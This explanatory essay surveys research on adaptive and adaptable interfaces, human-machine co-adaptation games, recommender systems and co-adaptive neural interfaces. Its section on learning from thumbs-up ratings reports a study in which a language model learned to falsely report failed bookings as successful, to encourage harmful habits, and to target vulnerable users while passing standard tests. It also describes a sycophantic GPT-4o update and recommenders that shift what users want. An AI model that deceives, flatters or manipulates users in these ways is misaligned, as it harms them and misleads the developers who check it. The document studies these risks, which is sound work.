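Software menus were an early test of this trade, because researchers can time how long people take to find a command. Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), used split menus, which put a few items above a line at the top so that people can reach them quickly. The experiment compared three versions:

- The static menu always had the same four items at the top. They were the ones each participant would need most often, which the researchers knew because they had set the task.
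- The adaptive menu started with the same four items but could replace one after any selection. It kept two that the person had used often and two they had used recently.
- The adaptable menu started with nothing at the top. Participants could move items there by clicking arrows, during a single break.

Each of the 27 students used all three menus. They made 200 selections, took a short break, and then repeated them. The sequence came from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word. The researchers disguised the commands. For example, "File" became "Cities". The table shows the average time for the second run.

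| Menu | All 27 participants | The 22 who customised sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds |

The static menu was faster than the adaptive one whatever order people used them in. The adaptable menu was faster than the adaptive one only for people who had already tried another version. Of the five who didn't customise sensibly, four had started with the adaptable menu. Findlater and McGrenere concluded that easy controls aren't enough, and that people may also need to see an example of how customising helps.

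These times also leave out the work of customising, which took 142 seconds on average. People who customised saved 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need about 1,100 selections to make up that time, which would take at least five months at the office assistant's pace. Someone whose only alternative is an ordinary menu would make up the time much sooner. In the first run, before anyone had customised, the adaptable menu was about 80 seconds slower than the static one.

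Fifteen participants liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Sixteen thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was never significantly faster than the static one. The comparison also put the adaptive menu at a disadvantage, because it started with the best four items for the whole task and could improve on them only by adapting to short bursts of use.

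### Why some adaptive interfaces work

Other experiments had given conflicting results. In 1985 Greenberg and Witten found that people looked up names in a telephone directory faster when the menus adapted. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989), Mitchell and Shneiderman had 63 people use menus that moved the most frequently chosen items to the top. They were slower with these menus, found them disorienting and strongly preferred the fixed ones.

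*Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) suggests several reasons for the disagreement. The telephone directory had over a thousand entries, too many for people to learn where each one was, so they lost little when it changed. How often a menu changes may also matter. An earlier study had very positive results with split menus that changed at most once per session, while Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu could change after every click.

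It also matters whether the software moves a command or copies it. Gajos and colleagues built one version of Word that copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and another that moved them out of their menus onto the main toolbar. The 26 people who edited documents with these and two other versions ranked the copying version highest, even though moving should have saved more clicks because it promoted only the buttons that were hard to reach. In a second experiment, eight people pressed buttons as quickly as they could. They were significantly faster with the copying version than with the ordinary toolbars, while the gain from moving could have been due to chance. Copying left the familiar layout alone, so people could ignore the new toolbar if it didn't help.

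Adaptive software can follow a simple rule that people understand or a more complex one that guesses better. To compare the benefits of predictability and accuracy, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, gave 23 people a toolbar with copies of eight buttons. The predictable version showed the eight buttons the person had used most recently, while the buttons in the other version changed at random. The researchers arranged the task so that the toolbar contained the button people needed either 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

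| Toolbar | Time taken | Felt in control (out of 7) | Felt frustrated (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Greater accuracy and greater predictability both made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made them faster. The researchers took this as a reason to consider machine-learning methods for interfaces, even when users can't follow how those methods work.

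That conclusion depends on wrong guesses doing little harm. If the toolbar didn't have the right button, people only had to glance at it and go back to the ordinary menu. In *An empirical assessment of adaptation techniques*, Tsandilas and Schraefel (2005) found that the benefits and drawbacks of adaptation vary with the technique and its accuracy. Software that can hide a command someone needs has to guess right more often than software that only offers a shortcut. The toolbar experiment also can't show that accuracy matters more in general, because 20 points of accuracy and a switch from random buttons to recent ones can't be measured on a common scale.

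Automatic adaptation has a stronger case when customising is itself difficult. The research system SUPPLE generated whole interfaces, including for people with motor impairments. Someone with a tremor may need large, widely spaced buttons, but to request them on a normal settings page, she would have to hit the small targets that cause her trouble. Software that can work out a suitable layout for her can also keep it fixed, so she doesn't face a menu that changes after every click. After six years of work on SUPPLE, Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock (2008) argued for interfaces adapted to a person's devices, tasks and preferences. Customising is also a problem in neural interfaces, because nobody could set a decoder's parameters by hand.

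### When a system should act unasked

A system that adapts by itself needs a rule for when to act on a guess. Horvitz worked out such a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. When someone opened an email, it estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment or see their calendar. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

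The right choice depends on how good each outcome would be. These invented values run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0.1 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Leave asking aside for a moment. If the user wants an appointment, acting is better than doing nothing by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is the gain from acting rightly. If she doesn't, acting is worse by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is the loss from acting wrongly. Let *p* be the probability that she wants an appointment. LookOut should act when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

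*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss.

Rearranging this gives

*p* > loss / (loss + gain) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

LookOut should therefore act if its confidence is above 60 per cent. The same calculation gives the 80 per cent threshold for accepting Marvin's advice.

The threshold for acting depends on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so the threshold rises. If she is in a hurry, doing nothing when she needs help is worse for her, so the threshold falls.

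If LookOut can also ask the user, the values in the table mean it should do nothing below about 29 per cent, ask between 29 and 88 per cent, and act only above 88 per cent. At 60 per cent, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.64 on average, while asking is worth 0.86. But if the program asked about every email, the questions would become a nuisance, and asking would need lower values in the table.

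LookOut was also partly adaptable. Users could control how readily it acted by changing the values or setting the two thresholds themselves, and the system then selected an action for each email. A system can also help users work out which changes are worthwhile, but leave them to make each change. Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004), in *What role can adaptive support play in an adaptable system?*, simulated how people customise software and found that some ways of doing it are more efficient than others. They used the results to suggest how a system could help its users customise.

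Horvitz's rule depends on a good estimate of *p*, and systems often have little to base one on. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 10 modelled uncertainty about the person. Most of those 10 relied on broad traits, self-reports, or how much people had relied on the AI, rather than a live estimate of the person's state.

### Who changes the level of automation

In aircraft, cars and control rooms, a wrong guess can do far more harm than a misplaced button. According to *What to Automate* (2013), designers have traditionally fixed the level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine controls. Adaptable automation lets the operator change this level, as pilots can with an autopilot, while adaptive automation changes it by itself.

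An adaptive system needs a trigger for switching. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, physical signs of strain, models of what the operator is thinking, and combinations of these. The boundary between adaptive and adaptable automation is not always clear. If operators report that they are overloaded and the system takes over some of their work, some researchers call the system adaptable because the machine didn't start the change.

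Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, favors letting the operator adjust the system and calls this adaptable control the forefront of human-automation teaming. One reason to agree is that operators may know things the sensors can't detect, such as a change of plan a colleague has just mentioned. Operators also know that control has switched when they make the switch themselves, but if the machine makes it, they may be unsure for a moment whether they or the machine is in control.

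The main argument against leaving adjustment to users is that the people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. In one laboratory experiment, half the participants could press a button to get ten seconds of automation while they handled several tasks. Each of the others got automation at the same times as one of these people but couldn't control it. The people with the button did worse at managing resources and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it more often also did worse at a tracking task.

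Both groups got the same amount of help, and those with the button could ask for it when they needed it, so the extra work of deciding may have hurt them more than the better timing helped. However, people who often pressed the button may have done so because they were already struggling. The experiment also doesn't show that adaptive automation would have done better, since the other group's automation followed someone else's schedule rather than their own needs.

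Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested people who controlled uncrewed vehicles with advice from an automated system. Some could choose how much the system revealed about its advice, while others had a fixed level. More transparency helped people judge when to use the advice, but letting them choose the level made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. A designer who knows that one setting is better for nearly everyone may do more good by making it the default than by adding another choice.

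Automatic switching can also go wrong. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted drivers, describes two uses for it. The system could take over when someone has too much to do, or hand control back when they stop paying attention. In the second case, the car would give control to a driver who isn't looking at the road, so the amount of warning would matter a great deal.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments since 2000, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust developed better when the system responded to events or to the person's state, made its changes clear, and let the person override them quickly. Opaque or badly timed switching could damage trust and make it harder for people to keep their skills. These findings concern adaptive automation, so they don't show whether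 operators would do better if they made the switch themselves. They do suggest that a system can safely initiate more changes itself if people can see and reverse them.

### Chatbot memory and custom instructions

Chatbots combine both approaches. Custom instructions are adaptable, since the user writes them and they stay the same until she edits them. A memory note is adaptable if she asks the chatbot to save it, and adaptive if the chatbot decides to save it. A system can also infer preferences without writing a note that anyone could read, for example from the edits people make to its drafts.

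The recipe user mentioned earlier could have written "I'm vegetarian and cook for three" in her custom instructions, but she would have had to think of it. Many people probably don't, if they behave like the students who didn't customise their menus because they hadn't seen what customising could do. Gajos and colleagues also describe research in which people who had customised their software often failed to update it when their work changed. So a custom instruction can go out of date, just as a saved note can. Custom instructions are safer for preferences that rarely change, such as British spelling, than for the details of a current project.

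A chatbot's wrong guess can last much longer than a wrong button on a toolbar. Suppose the woman asks for vegetarian recipes because a friend is visiting, and the chatbot has to decide whether to save a note that she is vegetarian herself. If the note is right, it saves her a minute in each of her next 20 conversations. If it is wrong, it costs her three minutes in each conversation until she removes it. Horvitz's rule then gives very different answers depending on whether she can see the note:

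| | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Save the note if the chance it is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the note and deletes it after one conversation | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 3/23, or 13% |
| She never finds it, and it affects all 20 | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 60/80, or 75% |

A chatbot that shows people what it has saved about them can act on much weaker guesses than one that doesn't, as long as people check the notes. Checking takes time, so a long list of trivial notes would use up some of the effort that memory is meant to save. When an inference is sensitive or doubtful, the chatbot could ask a question such as "Are you vegetarian, or is this for a guest?" Answering takes the user a few seconds and keeps the chatbot from acting on a wrong guess or ignoring a right one.

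The toolbar experiments are only a partial guide to what people would want here. Participants could see at once whether the toolbar had the right button, and on average they estimated its accuracy almost exactly, at 50 and 69 per cent. A chatbot user sees one answer and doesn't know what it would have been without the memory. She may think the chatbot has few good fish recipes, when it has stopped suggesting them to her.

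In that respect, memory is more like the version of Word that moved buttons than the one that copied them, because an answer that uses the note replaces the ordinary one. A chatbot could instead answer the request as she wrote it and then offer a version that uses the note. That would make every answer longer, so it makes more sense for a new guess than for a preference she has already confirmed. It would also let her reject the guess before it shapes what she asks for next. Otherwise, a system that learns from her reactions may be learning from preferences it helped to create, or learning to flatter her.

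## Who ends up steering when both sides adapt?

When a chatbot and its user change each other, their goals and how they respond to each other determine which of them controls the outcome. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this precisely, but only with a number for how well each side is doing. Nobody has such a number for a chatbot's user, so researchers have studied the problem using games where they can assign one.

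### A game with a hidden partner

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play a game in which a person and a machine each pick one number. The person picks *h* by moving a cursor between −1 at the left edge of the window and 1 at the right, and the machine picks *m*. Each side tries to keep its own score low, and both scores depend on both numbers. The person sees a bar whose height shows her current score, but not the machine's number or score. The machine has access to its own score and her cursor's position, but not her score.

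The paper began as a 2023 preprint, which gives the costs as

person's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

The person's cost would be zero if she picked 0.1 and the machine picked 0.7. The machine's would be zero if both picked 0.

A side's best response is the choice that minimizes its cost, given what the other side is doing. If *m* stays fixed, the person's cost is lowest where its slope, *h* − *m*/3 + 2/15, is zero, so her best response is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. The same method gives *m* = *h* as the machine's best response.

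In a Nash equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can do better by changing alone. Putting *m* = *h* into the person's best response gives *h* = *h*/3 − 2/15, so *h* and *m* are both −0.2. The person's loss is then 0.144.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads, choosing with the other's response in mind. Suppose the machine instantly copies the person. She can't see this happen, but whenever she moves the cursor, both numbers change. Replacing *m* with *h* in her cost gives

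0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096,

which is lowest at *h* = 0.2, where she pays 0.08. She does better than at the Nash equilibrium because the machine follows her, and the machine's cost is 0.02 in both cases.

The machine can also choose how strongly to respond. If it always picks *L* times her number, her cost becomes

0.096 + (2/15 − 22*L*/75)*h* + (a positive number) × *h*².

With *L* = 1, the middle term is negative for positive *h*, so she gains by moving right. With *L* = 5/11, the middle term disappears and her best choice is 0. The machine then also picks 0, which is its optimum, and her cost is 0.096. She still controls the cursor, but the machine has changed her cost at each position. Game theorists call this outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

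| The machine's rule | Where they settle (*h*, *m*) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at −0.2 | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copy the person | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Move about 1.35 times as far as the person | (0.28, 0.37) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Move 5/11 as far as the person | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

### What people did in the game

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online, and gave the machine a different way of learning in each.

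In the first, the machine repeatedly moved its number some fraction of the way towards the person's. At the slowest setting the machine's number stayed at −0.2, and at the fastest it matched the person's immediately. People's typical choices shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest, so the person did better when the machine adapted quickly. People seem to have learned how the bar responded to their movements, including the machine's hidden reaction, because players who treated the machine's number as fixed at every moment would not have made this shift.

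In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person reacted to it by slightly changing its number between trials and measuring how far she moved in response. It then chose the best rule for someone who reacted that way. She adapted to the new rule, and the machine estimated again. After ten rounds, both sides' ways of responding had moved towards the third row of the table, although the shift in the numbers they picked was not statistically significant. The machine's estimates of people's reactions were about right, yet the change left the person better off and the machine worse off.

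The third machine adjusted *L* without modeling the person. It tried two slightly different values, compared its own costs, and moved *L* toward the value with the lower cost. After ten rounds, its cost was not significantly different from zero, the lowest possible. The final values of *L* differed significantly from the predicted 5/11, so the theory predicted the outcome better than it predicted the *L* that produced it. People still chose well given what the machine did, but their costs were higher than when the machine copied them.

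The machine's learning rule, which its designers chose, largely determined who benefited. The person still did better when steered, with a loss of 0.096, than at the Nash equilibrium, where her loss is 0.144. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its rule too, though a machine could then reason one step further.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) compared a display of the current cost with a heat map of nearby costs and found that different feedback can change the outcome. The partner also matters. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), two people playing physical games against each other mostly reached Nash equilibria, while one person playing both sides, with a hand for each, found cooperative solutions.

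These games are far simpler than most uses of AI. Players in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments controlled one number for 10 to 14 minutes, and the experimenters set their goal. Researchers have used similar games to model a user and the decoder in a neural interface, where the goal is also fairly clear. A chatbot's user has many goals, may not be sure of them, and can change them during the conversation.

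### Systems that change what people want

A recommender system, which picks the videos or posts in people's feeds, can keep them engaged by finding things they like or by changing what they like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drifted towards what they expected the system to offer. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

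The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. The long-term system pushed nearly everyone's preferences towards the same predictable spot, and the short-term system did so to a lesser degree. A third system also aimed for long-term engagement, but its training rewarded it for choices that would have suited both users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. The table shows how users' choices scored under each set of preferences.

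| Engagement judged by | Short-term system | Long-term system | Long-term system with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current engagement would choose the long-term system, even though it had no value to users when judged by what they originally wanted. But Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that the system benefited from shifting users' preferences, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have. Their results show that this incentive can exist, but they don't show how common it is.

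*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematical model of AI decisions, which assigns one reward to each step the AI takes. In the paper's version, the reward *R*<sub>θ</sub> depends on the person's current preferences, θ, which the AI's actions can change. If an app gradually turns someone who loved long documentaries into someone who prefers short clips, another hour of clips is good by her new preferences and bad by her old ones. The model doesn't determine which preferences to use, and the paper argues that existing alignment techniques may reward questionable influence on people's preferences.

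### Learning from a thumbs-up

Language models can learn from approval too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with these users, another language model supplied the users' ratings, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

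In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users described a harmful habit and rewarded the model for encouraging it. The model had behaved well at the start, but it learned to encourage the habit.

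Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else suitable advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. A developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

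Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the filtering replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from travelling.

No real people took part in these experiments, and the descriptions of vulnerable users often suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations may offer weaker clues. Still, the experiments show a risk of learning from users rather than paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, but a user reveals a lot about herself in conversation, and a memory feature can add more.

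OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

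Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. Those users' approval was weak evidence of quality, because the model's training had also rewarded approval. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the flattery.

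In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. Participants still rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

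If developers train on such ratings, a feedback loop can form in which people reward flattery, the model flatters more, and people rely on it more. The study tested how people respond to flattery but didn't retrain a model on their ratings, so it doesn't show how far this loop would go. The 2026 review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* uses the findings to support treating sycophancy as a risk to people's psychological and social wellbeing, not only as a technical fault.

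### How a small bias grows

People can pick up a system's errors even when it isn't trying to please them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed one bias from people to an AI and back to other people:

1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time.
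2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers. It answered "sad" for 65 per cent of new groups.
3. Another 50 people judged faces and then saw the network's answer each time. Before meeting the AI, they had answered "sad" 50 per cent of the time. By the last block of trials with it, their own first answers were "sad" 61 per cent of the time.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers were random except that 53 per cent were "sad". A network that also answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time would match them in about 50.2 per cent of cases (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answered "sad" would match 53 per cent. When the researchers trained a network on labels like these, it always answered "sad". When they used accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias.

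Glickman and Sharot repeated the process with people in place of the network, and the bias did not grow. Part of the difference came from what people believed about their partner. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 17 per cent when they thought the same AI was a person. The bias still grew when they thought the AI was a person, but more slowly, so the AI's consistent errors also contributed.

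The effect extended beyond faces. In another experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Participants picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

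These experiments covered only one round of the feedback loop. The researchers did not train a new network on responses from the people who had become more biased, so they can't say whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also did not test whether the bias lasted after people stopped seeing the AI's answers.

### Telling help from manipulation

Influence can also make people better at what they are trying to do. Glickman and Sharot found that people judged the direction of moving dots more accurately after working with an accurate AI. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, some groups learned from machine players, and later generations in those groups still made more machine-like moves than those in groups without machines. Go players who learned from AI programs also changed how they played, and their moves improved.

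A system's influence serves a person's goals when it helps her get something she wanted, or would still want if she understood how the system had affected her. It replaces her goals when it leads her to want something that suits the system better, and she would object if she knew. Suppose a music service plays someone more and more jazz until it becomes her favourite. Her listening history could look the same whether she is delighted to have discovered jazz or the service pushed it because it was cheap to license.

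The cursor game has the same problem. An observer who saw the cursor settle at 0 couldn't tell whether the player wanted it there or the machine had made 0 her best available choice. Chasnov and colleagues could tell only because they had assigned her cost. Outside the laboratory, a system has to infer what people want from what they do. The assistive robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* estimates a person's cost while the two move together, and for one typical participant the estimate settled in about 20 seconds. If a system has already changed how someone behaves, such an estimate may partly reflect the system's own influence.

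Asking people doesn't fully solve this. In the dot task, participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. The researchers could tell good influence from bad because the task had a correct answer, which musical taste doesn't have.

Comparing people's preferences with their earlier ones can reveal a change, but a system that tried to prevent every change would also stop a listener from discovering that she likes jazz. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with random recommendations allows for some natural change, though few people would choose a random feed as a guide to what they really want. Someone could also explain to the listener why the service plays so much jazz, let her use it for a while without that preference built in, and then ask which version she wants to keep. Her answer would be better evidence than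 her clicks, but getting it would take more time, and her tastes might already have changed.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the system that aimed for long-term engagement changed people's preferences the most. A user who says she is satisfied a year later is judging by her preferences at that time, which the chatbot may have helped form.

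## How do brain-computer interfaces and prostheses learn together with their users?

Neural interfaces include brain-computer interfaces and myoelectric interfaces. A brain-computer interface takes signals from the brain through electrodes on the scalp or inside the head. A myoelectric interface uses the electrical activity of muscles, which electrodes can pick up through the skin. When someone uses either kind to steer a cursor to a letter on the screen or a prosthetic hand to a cup, researchers can measure how far the device misses and whether the error shrinks as the person and the software learn.

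Every neural interface combines an encoder, which is the user's mapping from intention to brain or muscle signals, and a decoder, which is the algorithm that turns those signals into commands for the device.

### One signal round the loop

Suppose a woman with electrodes on her forearm wants to move a cursor 10 centimetres to the right.

1. **Intention.** She sees the target and decides to move right.
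2. **Encoder.** Her nervous system turns the intention into muscle contractions. She has found that bending her wrist outwards more or less works.
3. **Recorded signal.** The electrodes measure muscle activity at several points on her arm.
4. **Decoder.** The software multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. If two electrodes read 20 and 5, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the cursor moves right at 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 centimetres a second.
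5. **Movement.** The cursor sets off to the right but stops short.
6. **Visual feedback.** She sees how far it is from the target.
7. **Correction.** She contracts her muscles again to close the gap.

This corrects one movement, but she has learned only if she starts the next one with different contractions, which means that her encoder has changed. The decoder can also learn, by changing its weights, but this requires evidence of what she intended. During practice the software has the target's location, but in ordinary use the evidence has to come from other signals. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes a system that used the brain's response to errors. Over a six-hour experiment with ten people, this improved decoding accuracy by about 20 per cent.

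### Fixed and adapting decoders

If the decoder never changes, the user has to do all the learning. Madduri's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, compares this to learning to ride a bike. It cites a 2009 monkey study in which Ganguly and Carmena kept both the decoder and the recorded neurons the same. With long practice, the monkeys improved, quickly recovered their skill each day, and developed a stable pattern of brain activity for the task.

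A fixed decoder has drawbacks, though. A new interface can take hours or days to learn, and the signals change. An implant may pick up different neurons from one day to the next, and electrodes can slip on the skin. In *Online Unsupervised Adaptation of Latent Representation for Myoelectric Control During User-Decoder Co-Adaptation*, researchers deliberately shifted the electrodes while people controlled a prosthetic hand. Once the decoder had adapted, people could move cups about as quickly as before the shift.

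Users can sometimes master a decoder that keeps changing. Animals in a 2014 study by Orsborn and colleagues developed stable brain activity while the decoder adapted, according to Madduri. Their skill also returned quickly each day and held up when the context changed. In a 2020 study by Silversmith and colleagues, an adapting decoder performed consistently for months. After finding a stable way to steer a cursor in two dimensions, the participant learned to add a mouse click without getting worse at steering. These studies suggest that people can build on what they know if the decoder doesn't change too much at once, but they involved very few users.

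Users also need to learn which signals the decoder recognises. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* describes how researchers preparing a competitor for the 2024 Cybathlon, a contest for people with disabilities who use assistive technology, adapted the dinosaur game from Google's Chrome browser. The game slows down before an obstacle and prompts the player to imagine a particular movement. For three seconds, a bar rises when the decoder recognises that movement and falls when it doesn't. If the bar gets high enough, the dinosaur jumps. The player can try different ways of imagining the movement and see immediately which ones work, and the researchers can use the record of jumps to track how well the decoder is working.

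### Why learning rates have to match

Problems can arise when the user and the decoder both try to correct the same error. Suppose the cursor misses by 10 centimetres. Before the next attempt, the user's learning corrects a share *a* of the error and the decoder's learning corrects a share *b*, and neither allows for the other. Then

new error = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old error.

In the table, a minus sign means that the cursor misses on the other side.

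| User corrects (*a*) | Decoder corrects (*b*) | Error at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 cm | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 cm | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 10 cm | −7 | 4.9 | −3.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 10 cm | −11 | 12.1 | −13.3 |

The error shrinks only if *a* and *b* add up to more than 0 and less than 2. A decoder with *b* = 1.7 overcorrects badly, but it still gets closer to the target if the user doesn't adapt. It fails with a user who learns at a sensible rate. Developers could miss this if they tested the decoder only on recorded signals, because a recording doesn't react to the decoder. Madduri notes that a decoder's performance on recordings doesn't necessarily predict its performance in live use.

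Müller and colleagues (2017) modeled a person and a decoder that share one objective, and predicted that the decoder would work best within a limited range of learning rates. According to Madduri, they confirmed this in an experiment where people tracked a target with a mouse. In an earlier model, described in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013), simulated performance improved as the encoder and decoder adapted to each other.

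Real signals are also noisy, which is another reason not to learn too fast. *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* found in simulations that a decoder that made small corrections adapted slowly and incompletely, while larger corrections made it adapt faster but amplified the noise. The researchers then tried varying the size of the corrections to get the advantages of both.

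### An experiment with forearm muscles

In 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published one of the most detailed tests of these ideas, by Maneeshika Madduri, Amy Orsborn, Samuel Burden and their colleagues at the University of Washington. Burden had also worked on the cursor game with Chasnov. Meta Reality Labs Research partly funded the work, according to Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, a university article. Meta makes a wristband that reads muscle signals, and Orsborn advises Meta Reality Labs. Madduri's dissertation describes the model and the experiment.

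In the simplest version of the model, the target is at 1. The user's encoder produces a signal of size *E*, and the decoder multiplies it by *D*, so the cursor ends up at *DE*. The user and the decoder each try to minimise a cost:

user's cost = (1 − *DE*)² + *pE*²

decoder's cost = (1 − *DE*)² + *qD*².

Both cost functions add a penalty for effort to the same tracking error, (1 − *DE*)². Effort means muscle activity for the user and the size of the weights for the decoder. The numbers *p* and *q* determine how much the penalty counts.

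At the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone,

*DE* = 1 − √(*pq*) and *D*/*E* = √(*p*/*q*).

Suppose *p* stays at 0.04 and the designers raise the decoder's penalty.

| | *q* = 0.04 | *q* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's multiplier (*D*) | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| User's signal (*E*) | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| Where the cursor ends up (*DE*) | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The decoder amplifies the signal less, so the user works harder, and the cursor ends up in nearly the same place. In another solution, *D* and *E* are both negative, so the user produces the opposite signal and the decoder reverses it. Madduri therefore expected that the decoder's starting weights could affect which solution the user and decoder reached without affecting how well they tracked the target.

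The model also predicts that learning too fast can stop the two sides from settling. Without effort penalties, the tracking error near a solution shrinks or grows by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, as in the earlier table. *D* = 1 with *E* = 1 also works as well as *D* = 0.5 with *E* = 2, so nothing makes the two sides settle on one pair. Penalties make them settle on one pair, and also change the limits on learning. In Madduri's example, where both penalties are 0.5, each side's rate has its own limit, instead of one limit applying to their sum. The rates that made the error grow in the table would then be within the limits. How closely the rates must match therefore depends on what each side minimises.

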